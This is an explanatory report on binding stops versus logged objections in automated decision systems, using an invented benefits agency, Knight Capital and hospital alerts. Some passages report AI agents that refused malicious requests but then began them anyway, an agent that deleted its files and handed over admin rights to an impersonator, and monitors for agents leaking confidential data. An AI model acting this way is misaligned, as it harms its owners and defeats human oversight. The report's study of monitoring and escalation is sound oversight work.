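# Binding stops in automated decision systems: who can halt processing, and whether flags are acted on

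## Logged objections and binding stops: the difference and how to measure it

An automated decision pipeline is a sequence of software steps, with or without human steps in between, that takes in cases and produces decisions that affect people. Welfare agencies use such pipelines to start and end payments, brokers use them to send orders to stock exchanges, and hospitals use them to check prescriptions. Most pipelines include a way to object, such as a letter from a claimant, a box a clerk can tick, or an alert from a monitoring program. A flag is any such signal, from a person or a monitor, that a decision or the system may be harmful, wrong or unauthorised.

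In some pipelines, the software records a flag as a logged objection and continues processing. In others, a flag triggers a binding stop, meaning the next step cannot run until someone entitled to resolve the flag has done so. An organisation with either design can truthfully say that people may object. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that stopping is more an institutional practice than a device, because someone must have the authority to stop, based on agreed evidence, and that the EU AI Act's call for a "stop" button settles neither who has that authority nor what evidence is required.

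### A pipeline, step by step

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, defines an automated system broadly as any computer system that does part or all of the work of an administrative decision. Such a system may make the decision itself, recommend one to an official, summarise a file, or only gather facts, for example by matching a claimant's record against data from elsewhere.

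This section uses an invented example, with made-up figures, of an agency that pays a benefit. The agency's pipeline loads the day's cases, matches each record against tax data, applies a rule about who still qualifies, writes a letter, and instructs the payment system to end the benefit. It cancels 500 benefits a day. On an ordinary day, people flag 10 of those cancellations, and the agency's reviewers uphold 3 of those flags.

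The payment instruction is the step to watch, because a mistake in the tax match affects only the database until that instruction runs. After that, the mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

### The waiting test

A binding stop holds the next step until someone has resolved the flag, whereas a logged objection is recorded while processing continues. Suppose a claimant's daughter phones to say that the tax record belongs to another man of the same name. If the clerk notes this in the file but the payment instruction goes out anyway, the agency has only logged an objection. Under a binding stop, the instruction could not go out until a reviewer with the authority to decide had looked at the record.

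The nearest published version of this test is in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which sorts human involvement in AI systems by its causal role. A human is a "gate" when the process can produce no output without that person's contribution. A human is a "switch" when the process runs by default and the person can step in to prevent or change the output. Baum and Laux place the division between gates and switches in the middle of an older scale of automation levels, between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, so it does nothing if the human doesn't respond. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and acts if no veto comes.

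A binding stop combines features of a switch and a gate. The pipeline runs by default, as with a switch, but a flagged case is held for review, as with a gate. A veto window therefore passes the waiting test only if raising the flag also stops the clock. If the clock keeps running, the system acts when time runs out, even if the reviewer is still reading, and the flag is only a logged objection.

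For Baum and Laux, intervention must be possible before the output takes effect, however long that takes. An agency that releases its decisions once a week meets this test if a batch review pulls out the flagged cases first. A monitor fails it by reporting a bad payment even a millisecond after the payment becomes irreversible.

Whether a system waits for a person can also vary from step to step. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could object. Waiting therefore has to be assessed for each step separately. If an agency held the letter but let the payment instruction run, the claimant would have no money and no explanation, which is probably worse than no stop at all.

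The test does not measure the quality of review. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every held case still satisfies it, though Baum and Laux warn that this kind of rubber-stamping is not real oversight. Waiting gives the reviewer a chance to protect the person in that case, but whether the reviewer uses it has to be measured.

### What logs, dashboards, emails and appeals are good for

Much of what organisations offer as a check on automation fails the waiting test and is useful all the same.

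Logs are the clearest example of recording a decision without stopping it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants automated systems to generate an audit trail that covers every decision point and that users cannot alter. With such a trail, testers can replay decisions, officials can give a claimant proper reasons, and outside reviewers can check whether the agency applied the right law. When a rule turns out to be faulty, the trail is also the obvious way to find everyone it affected. But none of this delays a payment instruction. Baum and Laux make the same point about daily logs and weekly audits, which let a reader correct what the system does in future but not the decisions already logged.

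A system can both log an objection and stop processing. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026), a design for company AI systems, includes "hard stops" that do both. If a requested calculation conflicts with the company's own standard for a metric, the system halts execution, sends the conflict to someone for explicit resolution, and records the halt as its own entry in the audit trail.

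In 2012, emails and a dashboard at the US broker Knight Capital showed signs of a trading fault but did not stop it, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July, Knight installed new code on its order router, the software that sends trades to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held defective code that Knight had stopped using years before, and incoming orders triggered it on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff, naming the router and an error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. After the open, senior staff watched a huge position build up on the firm's main risk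 dashboard. But Knight had not linked the dashboard to order entry, so exceeding a limit could not halt an order. The dashboard did not display the limits either, so the person watching had to know them. The router kept sending orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

An email can give early notice if somebody is responsible for reading it. The SEC thought that a procedure for feeding those messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the whole event. A dashboard allows live correction if the person watching it has a working control within reach. The pipeline doesn't wait for either one and stops only when a person uses the control.

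A later appeal also fails the test, but because the decision has already taken effect. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls contesting a decision "a backward-looking ability" because it concerns altering a past decision. An appeal passes the test if it has suspensive effect, the legal rule that a challenge postpones the effect of a decision until the challenge is resolved.

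Ordinary appeals remain the main way for a person to get a wrong decision corrected, but it is less clear how much they help anyone else. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on public-sector AI, participants thought that individual contestation mostly serves the individual and has less potential to change the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting rule amendments. This would at least let outsiders see whether repeated successful appeals against a rule had changed it.

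### How much a stop covers, and two meanings of "override"

A stop can cover one case, a class of cases or the whole system. A hold is a binding stop on one case or one class while the rest of the pipeline runs.

How much to stop depends on what the flag is evidence of. A mistaken name match is a reason to hold one cancellation, while a badly written rule is a reason to hold every case it decides, since holds on single cases protect only the people who object, and many don't. If nobody can yet tell which cases are affected, stopping the whole pipeline may be the only safe choice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide warns that one error in design or operation can produce a very large number of invalid decisions. It describes turning off the affected parts of a system while trained officers decide by hand, and its list of possible remedies for large-scale errors starts with suspending the operation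 of decisions.

The word "override" causes a lot of confusion here, because people use it for two nearly opposite acts.

In an output override, a person replaces the system's decision in a case with a different one. Lawyers tend to use "override" in this sense. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian federal legislation, covers provisions that let a person replace an automated decision, and raises the question of whether the new decision is open to review on its merits.

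Hospital researchers usually use "override" in a different sense. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of doctors who prescribe a drug despite a warning on the screen. If the warning blocked the prescription, the override is a continuation order, meaning an entitled person's decision to continue processing after a stop has been invoked. If the warning merely appeared and the doctor clicked past it, there was no stop to lift. A continuation order sets aside the flag, whereas an output override sets aside the machine's decision. Readers can't interpret an "override rate" until they know which of the two was counted.

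### The invented agency with a faulty rule

Suppose a faulty rule enters the invented agency's pipeline and makes 6% of its 500 daily cancellations wrong, affecting 30 people a day. Suppose also, as a best case, that someone flags the rule as soon as it goes live.

If the agency logs the objection and decides it after 10 working days, 30 × 10 = 300 people wrongly lose their benefit in the meantime. If the flag triggers a stop within one hour, about 4 people do, assuming an eight-hour working day (30 ÷ 8 = 3.75).

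The general form is simple:

wrong decisions after the flag = decisions per day × share that are wrong × days until the halt

A binding stop changes only the last factor, so it helps most when flags come early. It does nothing for people the rule affected before anyone noticed. If the first flag comes two days late, 60 more people lose their benefit under either design, for a total of 360 with logged objections and 64 with a binding stop. The gap is still large, but the ratio falls from about 80 to 1 to less than 6 to 1.

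It also has a price. Somebody still has to review the rule, and if that takes the same 10 days with the whole pipeline stopped, about 4,600 correct cancellations wait along with the wrong ones, and the agency goes on paying people who no longer qualify. A narrower hold is far cheaper. Say that the faulty rule decides only 50 of the 500 daily cases, including all 30 of the wrong ones:

| What the agency does | Wrong cancellations after the flag | Correct cancellations delayed |
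|---|---|---|
| Logs the objection, decides after 10 working days | 300 | 0 |
| Stops the whole pipeline within an hour | about 4 | about 4,600 |
| Holds only the class that the rule decides, within an hour | about 4 | about 200 |

All of this assumes that existing benefits continue when the pipeline stops. This is the pipeline's safe state, the condition defined in advance in which a stopped system does the least harm. In a pipeline that grants benefits, a stop would leave new claimants with nothing, and the calculation would give a different result.

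### Measuring what flags do

*Time to halt* is the time from the first flag to the last affected action. It has three stretches: noticing (until someone entitled to stop the system knows of the flag), deciding, and taking effect. Each has a different remedy. At Knight Capital the first email went out at about 8:01 and the bad orders ended at roughly 10:15, so the time to halt was about two and a quarter hours, although the orders ran for only 45 minutes. A faster off-switch would not have shortened the first hour and a half, which was purely a failure to notice, at a time when stopping the router would have cost very little.

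*Leakage* is the number of actions the system still carries out after somebody has ordered it to stop them. If the invented agency's manager orders the stop 20 minutes after the flag and the software stops at 60 minutes, about 42 cancellations leak through, two or three of them wrong. Leakage can also come from a part of the system that nobody thought to stop, since, as Perez notes, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that Australia's employment department took almost 10 months to pause a class of unlawful benefit cancellations after lawyers had raised the problem, and that 45 more people then lost payments automatically under a neighbouring provision.

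The *wrongful-stop rate* is the share of stops that review finds were not needed. Perez uses the red button beside an escalator to illustrate two opposite errors, failing to stop when necessary and stopping needlessly. In February 2026 a man fell and was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button; he later died. But anyone can press the button, and a needless press can also injure people. An organisation can eliminate wrongful stops by making everyone afraid of the button, so a rate of zero is not very reassuring. The tolerable rate depends on how much harm a needless stop does. If it extends a benefit by a few days, the harm is small.

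The *action rate* is the share of flags that change or halt what the system does. While the invented agency only logs objections, it upholds 3 of 10 flags, an action rate of 30%. Organisations can produce this number more easily than any other, but it is easy to misread. It ignores time, so a flag upheld after 10 days counts as much as one upheld within the hour. It also depends on the system's design. If the agency automatically held every flagged case, its action rate would rise to 100% with no improvement in its reviewers' judgement, and the wrongful-stop rate, at 7 in 10, would instead show how often flags were unjustified.

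A low action rate does not prove that an organisation ignores good flags, because many flags are wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* covers a hospital system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers checked 382 of the alerts against medical records and judged 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. A doctor who acted on only those 28 would have responded correctly to all 382, by the reviewers' judgement, with an action rate of just 7.3%. That figure is not an estimate for alerts in general, or even for that hospital, because the researchers drew their cases from 20 medications whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant.

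Flags that changed nothing still need a second look. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, shows how to do this. A researcher pulled the records behind 300 overridden warnings, an attending physician reviewed each case, and the two settled disagreements with a third reviewer. The result is the share of overrides that were appropriate, which is different from the override rate.

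The invented agency could do the same with the 7 flags it rejects each day. Its action rate is 30% whatever a second reviewer finds. If the reviewer agrees with all 7 rejections, the agency acted on every good flag it received. If the reviewer finds that 4 of the 7 flags were right, the agency rejected more good flags than it acted on.

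## What sets off a stop: flagged harm and contested authority

A flag can justify holding a case even when it is probably mistaken. The invented agency's reviewers uphold only 3 flags in 10, but a wrong cancellation may lead to someone losing their home, while delaying a correct one means paying a few more days of benefit.

This reasoning suits flagged harm, where someone claims that a decision is wrong or will hurt somebody. It is much less suited to contested authority, where someone disputes whether the system or its operator has the legal power, mandate or valid data to make the decision at all. For example, a daughter may say the agency has the wrong man, while a lawyer may say the agency's power expired in June. Both may want to stop the same payment instruction, but the agency should ask different things of them.

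### The threshold for a hold

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, H the harm that a hold avoids if it is right, and D the cost of a hold that turns out to be needless. Holding the case gains H with probability p and loses D with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when

pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (H + D)

Suppose H is 1,000 and D is 50, in the same unit. The threshold is then 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%. A flag that is right 30% of the time is well above that, and acting on it has an expected gain of 300 against an expected loss of 35. D would have to rise to about 430 before such a flag no longer justified a hold.

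Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The paper shows that the threshold depends on the decision-maker's values. In its version, a patient who weighs the treatment's harm twice as heavily needs twice the probability of disease before accepting it. A manager who answers for overpayments and a claimant facing eviction would also choose different thresholds from the same facts, so an agency has to settle H and D before the flags arrive.

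Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harm. If the agency defines p as the chance that a cancellation is wrong, H should be the average harm across all wrong cancellations, including those that affect people with savings. If it defines p as the chance of real hardship, it can't also reduce H to account for people who escape hardship.

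For a wider stop, the share of wrong decisions replaces p. In the earlier example, the faulty rule makes 30 of the day's 500 cancellations wrong, and all 30 are in a class of 50 cancellations.

| What the agency would hold | Chance that a held decision is wrong | If D = 50 (threshold 4.8%) | If D = 100 (threshold 9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged case | 30% | Hold | Hold |
| The class that the rule decides | 60% | Hold | Hold |
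| The whole pipeline | 6% | Stop | Keep running |

Stopping the whole pipeline for a day avoids 30,000 units of harm, but it causes 23,500 units if D is 50 and 47,000 if D is 100. The agency therefore needs a good estimate of D only for the broad stop, since the narrow stop is right at either value.

D can also grow when a stop lasts longer or covers more. Perez recounts how the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. A court blocked the order, faulting officials for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The costs outlasted the halt, because rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

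### Thresholds in AI agents

An AI agent is software built around a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as email or a database. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) reach much the same rule for when an agent should escalate, meaning hand a decision to a person. They prove that a well-calibrated agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). With an error cost of 1,050 and a labour cost of 50, it should escalate once its chance of error passes 4.8%, the same threshold as in the agency's case.

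In one test, eight language models each had to predict a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, after reading how accurate a simple predictor was on cases of that type. Each model then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini, the lowest of the eight, but 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. For two other models the fitted figure was above 100%, meaning they would escalate more than half the time even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

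Telling the models the costs helped some of them. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, the best policy was to answer only if p, the probability of being right, was at least 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between answering and escalating 62.0% of the time without the cost information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length. Training on worked cost calculations raised this to almost 100%, but it fell to about 84% when the prompt no longer stated the model's accuracy. Estimating p is apparently harder for the models than comparing it with a threshold, and they overrated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. An operator would do better to set the costs itself and measure p from past outcomes than to rely on an agent's judgment about when to escalate.

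Whether to escalate also depends on the reviewer's reliability. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a junior agent that can pass its work to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for escalating and L is the loss from an error. If the senior is right 80% of the time and the penalty is 5% of the loss, the junior should escalate only when its own chance of being right is below 75%. A less reliable senior lowers that threshold, so escalation is worthwhile in fewer cases.

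Many systems use cruder triggers, such as escalating after 20 attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this interrupts a task that needs 50 attempts and leaves a task that should take five stuck until the twentieth. It recommends updating the estimated chance of success at each step and escalating when it falls below 90% for a medical agent, or below 50% for one that summarises content. By the formula, 90% is correct if a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless escalation, a ratio that seems low for medicine.

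Agents may rarely escalate in practice. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites usage data in which they did so between 1% and 3% of the time, though such a rate can't show whether they escalated the right cases. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests with malicious requests in which agents refused in words but later took the first steps of the task anyway. The paper attributes this to software that doesn't treat a refusal as final. The agents were right to object, but their operators had built systems that only logged the objection. Making an explicit refusal trigger a hold would take little work.

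### Adding up single flags

One upheld flag is a reason to correct one case. Several on the same day may point to a bad rule, and the agency should decide in advance how many it takes to hold the whole class. It normally expects 3 upheld flags from a day's cancellations. If flags arrive independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k flags is

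e⁻³ × 3ᵏ ÷ k!

The probability of getting 9 or more upheld flags by chance in a day is about 0.4%. An agency that holds the class at 9 will therefore make about one false stop in a year of 250 working days. With a trigger of 8, it would make about three.

The trigger catches the faulty rule faster when more people complain. Suppose one in five of the 30 people wrongly cut off each day flags the decision, and reviewers uphold all of these flags. The expected count rises from 3 to 9, and the trigger has a 54% chance of going off for any one day's cancellations. If one in ten complains, the chance is 15%. If only one in thirty does, the chance is about 2%, and the trigger takes more than nine weeks on average to go off.

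A trigger based on upheld flags has to wait for a reviewer to decide each one, so at an agency that takes 10 working days, it works 10 working days late. Counting raw flags is faster but less sensitive. The agency expects 10 flags a day and would see 20 or more by chance on about 0.3% of days. With the same six extra complaints, a trigger set at 20 flags has only a 19% chance of going off on a given day, but it can go off that same evening.

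Counts of harm should also be adjusted for how much a system is used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) pairs every count with a measure of exposure, to separate systems that do more harm from those that people use more. If the invented agency doubled its cancellations with no change in quality, it would expect 6 upheld flags a day, and a trigger of 9 would go off on 15% of ordinary days. Real flags also cluster, for instance after a television report, so the Poisson figure probably understates false stops. The agency should check the figure against its own records.

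Flags can also show which class to hold. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people the system affects. Because some groups complain more readily than others, the paper assumes a limit on over-reporting and divides the group's over-representation by it. Suppose tenants make up 10% of cancellations, and the test establishes that they account for at least 30% of flags, three times their share. If they are at most twice as likely as the average person to report a given harm, their true risk is still at least 1.5 times the average. This conclusion is reliable only if the assumed limit is, and the limit can't be determined from the reports.

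The test is sequential, so the agency can check it after every report while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm about a group below a chosen level. The daily Poisson trigger, by contrast, keeps producing about one false stop a year. Dai and colleagues report that, in vaccine and mortgage data, their method identified groups known to have higher rates of harm using a fraction of the records that earlier analysts had used.

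### When the power to decide is in doubt

Suppose the agency's tax match is right 99% of the time, but a lawyer says the law allowing automatic cancellation lapsed last month. If the lawyer is right, then however accurate the match is, all of the day's 500 cancellations are defective, including those that a lawful decision-maker would also have made.

The threshold formula is a poor fit for disputes over authority because its p comes from the system's record of accuracy, which has no bearing on whether the power exists. Its H is also a poor fit, because a person who no longer qualifies loses little money when the agency cancels without authority. An agency that weighed harms case by case could therefore keep using a power it lacks as long as its results were good, which is part of what limits on official power are meant to prevent.

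A similar case involved facial recognition. Perez recounts that the photo company Everalbum trained a model on users' pictures without proper consent, and that in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the models it had built from that data, regardless of how well they recognised faces.

Disputes over authority take several forms, and a document can settle most of them.

| Form | At the invented agency | What would settle it |
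|---|---|---|
| Changed law | The software applies last year's rule on who qualifies | The text in force on the day of the decision |
| Missing delegation | No official ever authorised the software to exercise the power to cancel | The signed delegation |
| Disputed data | The tax office supplied the records for research only | The data-sharing agreement |
| Expired mandate | A pilot scheme ended on 30 June, but the pipeline still runs | The end date in the scheme's legal instrument |
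| Conflicting instructions | One manager orders a pause and another orders the run to continue | A decision by someone with authority over both |

A dispute over data can flag a harm or contest the agency's authority. If a record belongs to someone else, the agency should hold that one case, but if the agency had no right to use the records, every decision that relied on them is in doubt. In Europe, Articles 18 and 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people restrict or object to the use of their data in some circumstances.

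An order to stop can lack authority. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez notes that officials cited national-security powers but never published the directive or its precise legal basis. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied, and withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. Access was fully restored by 1 July. Complying first and arguing later is a sensible default when a pause is easy to undo, but a bad one when the "stop" does lasting damage. In another case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

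### What an objector should have to show

These disputes still involve probability, because the lawyer may be wrong, and a stop based on a bad legal argument is as disruptive as any other. But requiring proof at the outset would defeat the purpose, because the agency holds the delegations and data agreements, and the objector usually can't see them.

A workable minimum requires the objector to name the decisions affected, identify the source of authority that is missing or has changed, and give at least one checkable fact, such as a date or a provision. The agency then asks whether the objection, if true, would remove its power to decide. "An amendment of 1 July now requires a hearing first" passes this test, while "the rule is unfair" does not. The agency can answer the objection about the amendment by producing the law. If it can't, the hold should cover every decision that depends on the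 disputed power and no others.

Existing law has standards between suspicion and proof. Perez cites the US Supreme Court's recognition that employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. The same court requires more than a possibility of irreparable harm for a court order that halts conduct before trial. The standard for an internal hold can reasonably be lower than for a court order if the hold is short. Someone with legal training can often check an end date or a signature the same day.

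### Frivolous flags and tired reviewers

At a threshold of 4.8%, about 20 of every 21 holds are needless. Some people will flag a correct decision just to delay it, and reviewers who see 20 false alarms for each real one may stop reading carefully, an effect that hospital researchers have measured with prescribing alerts. If reviewers then catch only half of the wrong decisions they see, holding a wrong decision prevents only 500 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises to 9.1%.

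In medicine, too, a low-effort check can serve as a middle option between doing nothing and acting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests first.

The agency could do the same with a short automatic hold while a clerk makes a quick check. Suppose the hold and the check together count as a loss of 5 units, and the check is always right. Checking then beats doing nothing when p is above 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, and beats an immediate full hold when p is below 1 − 5 ÷ 50, or 90%. Almost every flag would get a brief check, and few would need a full review. Real checks make mistakes, which narrows the range, but a quick check still spares the reviewers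 most of the false alarms. The short hold has to last until the clerk decides, rather than expire on a timer.

Railways respond differently to the same alarm depending on the consequences of stopping. According to Perez, pulling the alarm on a modern British train applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, where stopping can strand people in a tunnel, the alarm alerts the driver, who decides whether to continue to the next platform. Misuse persists despite fines, but it is hardly a reason to remove the alarms. One operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

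Coordinated flags are harder to handle. If the invented agency puts a class on hold at 20 raw flags, ten people who agree to complain on the same morning have a better than even chance of triggering the hold. But coordinated flags can also be correct, since an advice charity might send in 20 valid ones about the same rule. The agency can let a raw count trigger only a short hold and a check of a few sampled cases, and require upheld flags for a longer hold.

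### Harms too gradual for any one flag

Suppose the agency's software rounds payments down, taking 2 units a month from each of 10,000 people. The threshold for holding any single payment is 50 ÷ 52, or 96%, and few people would complain about so small a sum. But together they lose 20,000 units a month, so a review of the rounding rule that costs 5,000 units pays for itself within weeks. Perez finds that existing law deals poorly with small losses spread across many people, because courts and agencies respond best once harm is large and visible.

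Counting over a longer period helps when at least some people complain. A fault that adds one upheld flag a day is almost impossible to detect with the daily trigger. Over 20 working days, it raises the expected count from 60 to 80, a level that chance alone would reach less than 1% of the time. The right count also depends on the harm. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed it. Two is a low count, but the harm in question is suicide. Even so, D may be substantial if the chatbot stops responding to someone in distress.

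An AI agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. The paper's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. From these it estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. In 72 recorded runs of an agent in a simulated environment, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 and wrongly flagged 13.

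Those results probably overstate the monitor's accuracy. The same rules produced most of its readings and most of the labels used to score it, and those rules could not detect whether an agent had removed private data from an email before sending it. Also, more than half of the test runs ended in a violation. If only 1% of real runs did, about 7.5% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. That would justify a hold with D at 50 but not at 100.

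Drift over weeks of use is even harder to catch. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents with long-term memory whose behaviour shifts over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step. Users may not object either. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that a drifting system can feel more useful and familiar to its user.

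Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how soon such drift begins. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, while the survey cites another estimate of about 1,000. Both figures come from simulations. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses real coding sessions and finds that models from ten organisations lose their usual assistant manner in long sessions. But its main comparison uses a single session, and it measures style of response rather than harm.

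A drift trigger also has to allow for ordinary noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same version of a model gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. An operator who stopped an agent whenever 3% of its answers changed would sometimes stop it because of noise alone. Real changes can also happen without any announcement. The same paper cites tests of ChatGPT-5 two months apart, under the same model name, in which the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Repeating a fixed set of questions on a schedule could reveal such a change even if no user complained.

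Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often someone checks the data, which makes them suitable for continuous monitoring. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends versions that respond only to changes that worsen performance, so that harmless changes don't trigger disruptive interventions. But better detection may not be enough. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through such detectors, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. In that study, the automatic response to the alarms did the damage, and the system lacked a response that would do limited harm when an alarm was wrong. For an AI agent, such a response could be to hold its outgoing emails and payments for an hour while someone checks a sample, before anyone considers withdrawing the agent.

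## Who may invoke a stop

At the invented benefit agency, five parties could place a hold: the claimant, the clerk who answers her daughter's call, the agency's own lawyers and auditors, an outside regulator or court, and a program that monitors the numbers. Each has different information about the same payment instruction. If all five could stop the whole pipeline, the agency would process very little. If each had to wait for a director's consent, a hold based on the daughter's information about the tax record would usually come after the payment had ended.

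### Perez's four questions

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can be stopped (and whether stopping it itself does damage), who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Most of the AI laws and frameworks he surveyed don't deal with stopping at all, and those that do mostly leave the last three questions open. The questions have fuller answers for older technologies, three of which he compares.

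| | Escalator | Process plant | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is possible to stop | One machine, at once and with little danger | A running reaction, in a set order, since an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a leak | One train, with effects on the trains around it |
| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers can raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers can act on it |
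| On what evidence | A hazard that anyone can see | Readings beyond limits that engineers set in advance | Triggers in the rule book, which differ by role |
| Whose knowledge counts | Any bystander's | Trained operators' and officials' | Passengers' and staff's |

The riskier it is to stop a system, the fewer people may stop it, however dangerous the system itself is. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, while fewer people may shut down a refinery, even though a refinery is far more dangerous. By that logic, almost anyone should be able to put a hold on a single benefit cancellation, because the hold costs a few days of payments and the agency can undo it. Fewer people should be able to halt the whole pipeline, because that would delay thousands of other cases.

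Giving everyone access to a stop doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In the Boston case of February 2026, two riders pulled briefly at a man trapped in an escalator and moved on, and a transit employee finally stopped it at 5:21 in the morning. After the man's death, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, Perez notes, it was stopped within about two minutes. That is encouraging, but two cases can't show whether the campaign, publicity about the death, or luck in who was standing there made the difference. Washington's transit authority once deliberately kept its escalator buttons obscure because it feared that pranksters would injure people. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. An agency that hides its objection form to discourage time-wasters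 similarly makes it harder for people with valid objections to use it.

### The affected person

The claimant, or her daughter, may be the only person who knows that the tax record belongs to another man. Neither of them can see the rule behind the decision or whether it has hurt anyone else. A hold on a cancellation does the claimant no harm, but a hold on a new application delays the applicant's money. Both claimants and applicants may worry about annoying the office that decides their case. The obvious misuse is flagging a correct decision to delay it, which does the agency little harm in a single case. A short automatic hold on the person's own case therefore suits this group best.

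A person who raises a flag also needs to know that it has arrived. In 2013 a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers this, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. The same thing happened in 2023 at Clapham Common, where around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out. A claimant who hears nothing for a week will also assume that nobody received the flag. An immediate message confirming the hold and stating what it covers would cost the agency almost nothing.

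### The front-line operator

Clerks, assessors and pilots see the individual case alongside the machine's output, which hardly anyone else does. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave frontline workers a role in shutdowns through its refinery rule. According to Perez, any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This leaves the decision to someone who knows how to bring the unit down safely. At the invented agency, a similar rule would let a clerk hold one case herself and recommend a hold on the whole class.

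People who have the authority to stop a process may not use it. When an aircraft close to landing is too fast, too high or otherwise badly placed, airline rules generally require the pilot to climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Pilots have the training and the controls to do this. But only about 3% of these unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 report by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation, which Perez cites. Most unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, so pilots learn that continuing usually works, while a go-around brings delay and questions.

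This figure is a strong argument against relying on discretion once the trigger is clear. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A payment pipeline can go further because payments, unlike aircraft, have no momentum. The software can place the hold itself when a known condition occurs, and the case then stays on hold until the operator orders it to continue and gives a reason.

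Operators can also misuse the power to stop processing. A clerk might hold a friend's cancellation, or any case that is tedious to process. The temptation is greater if the clerk can also replace the decision, because an output override can give someone money, while a hold can only delay a loss. This worry is central to a dispute in Australia.

### Australia's aged-care assessors

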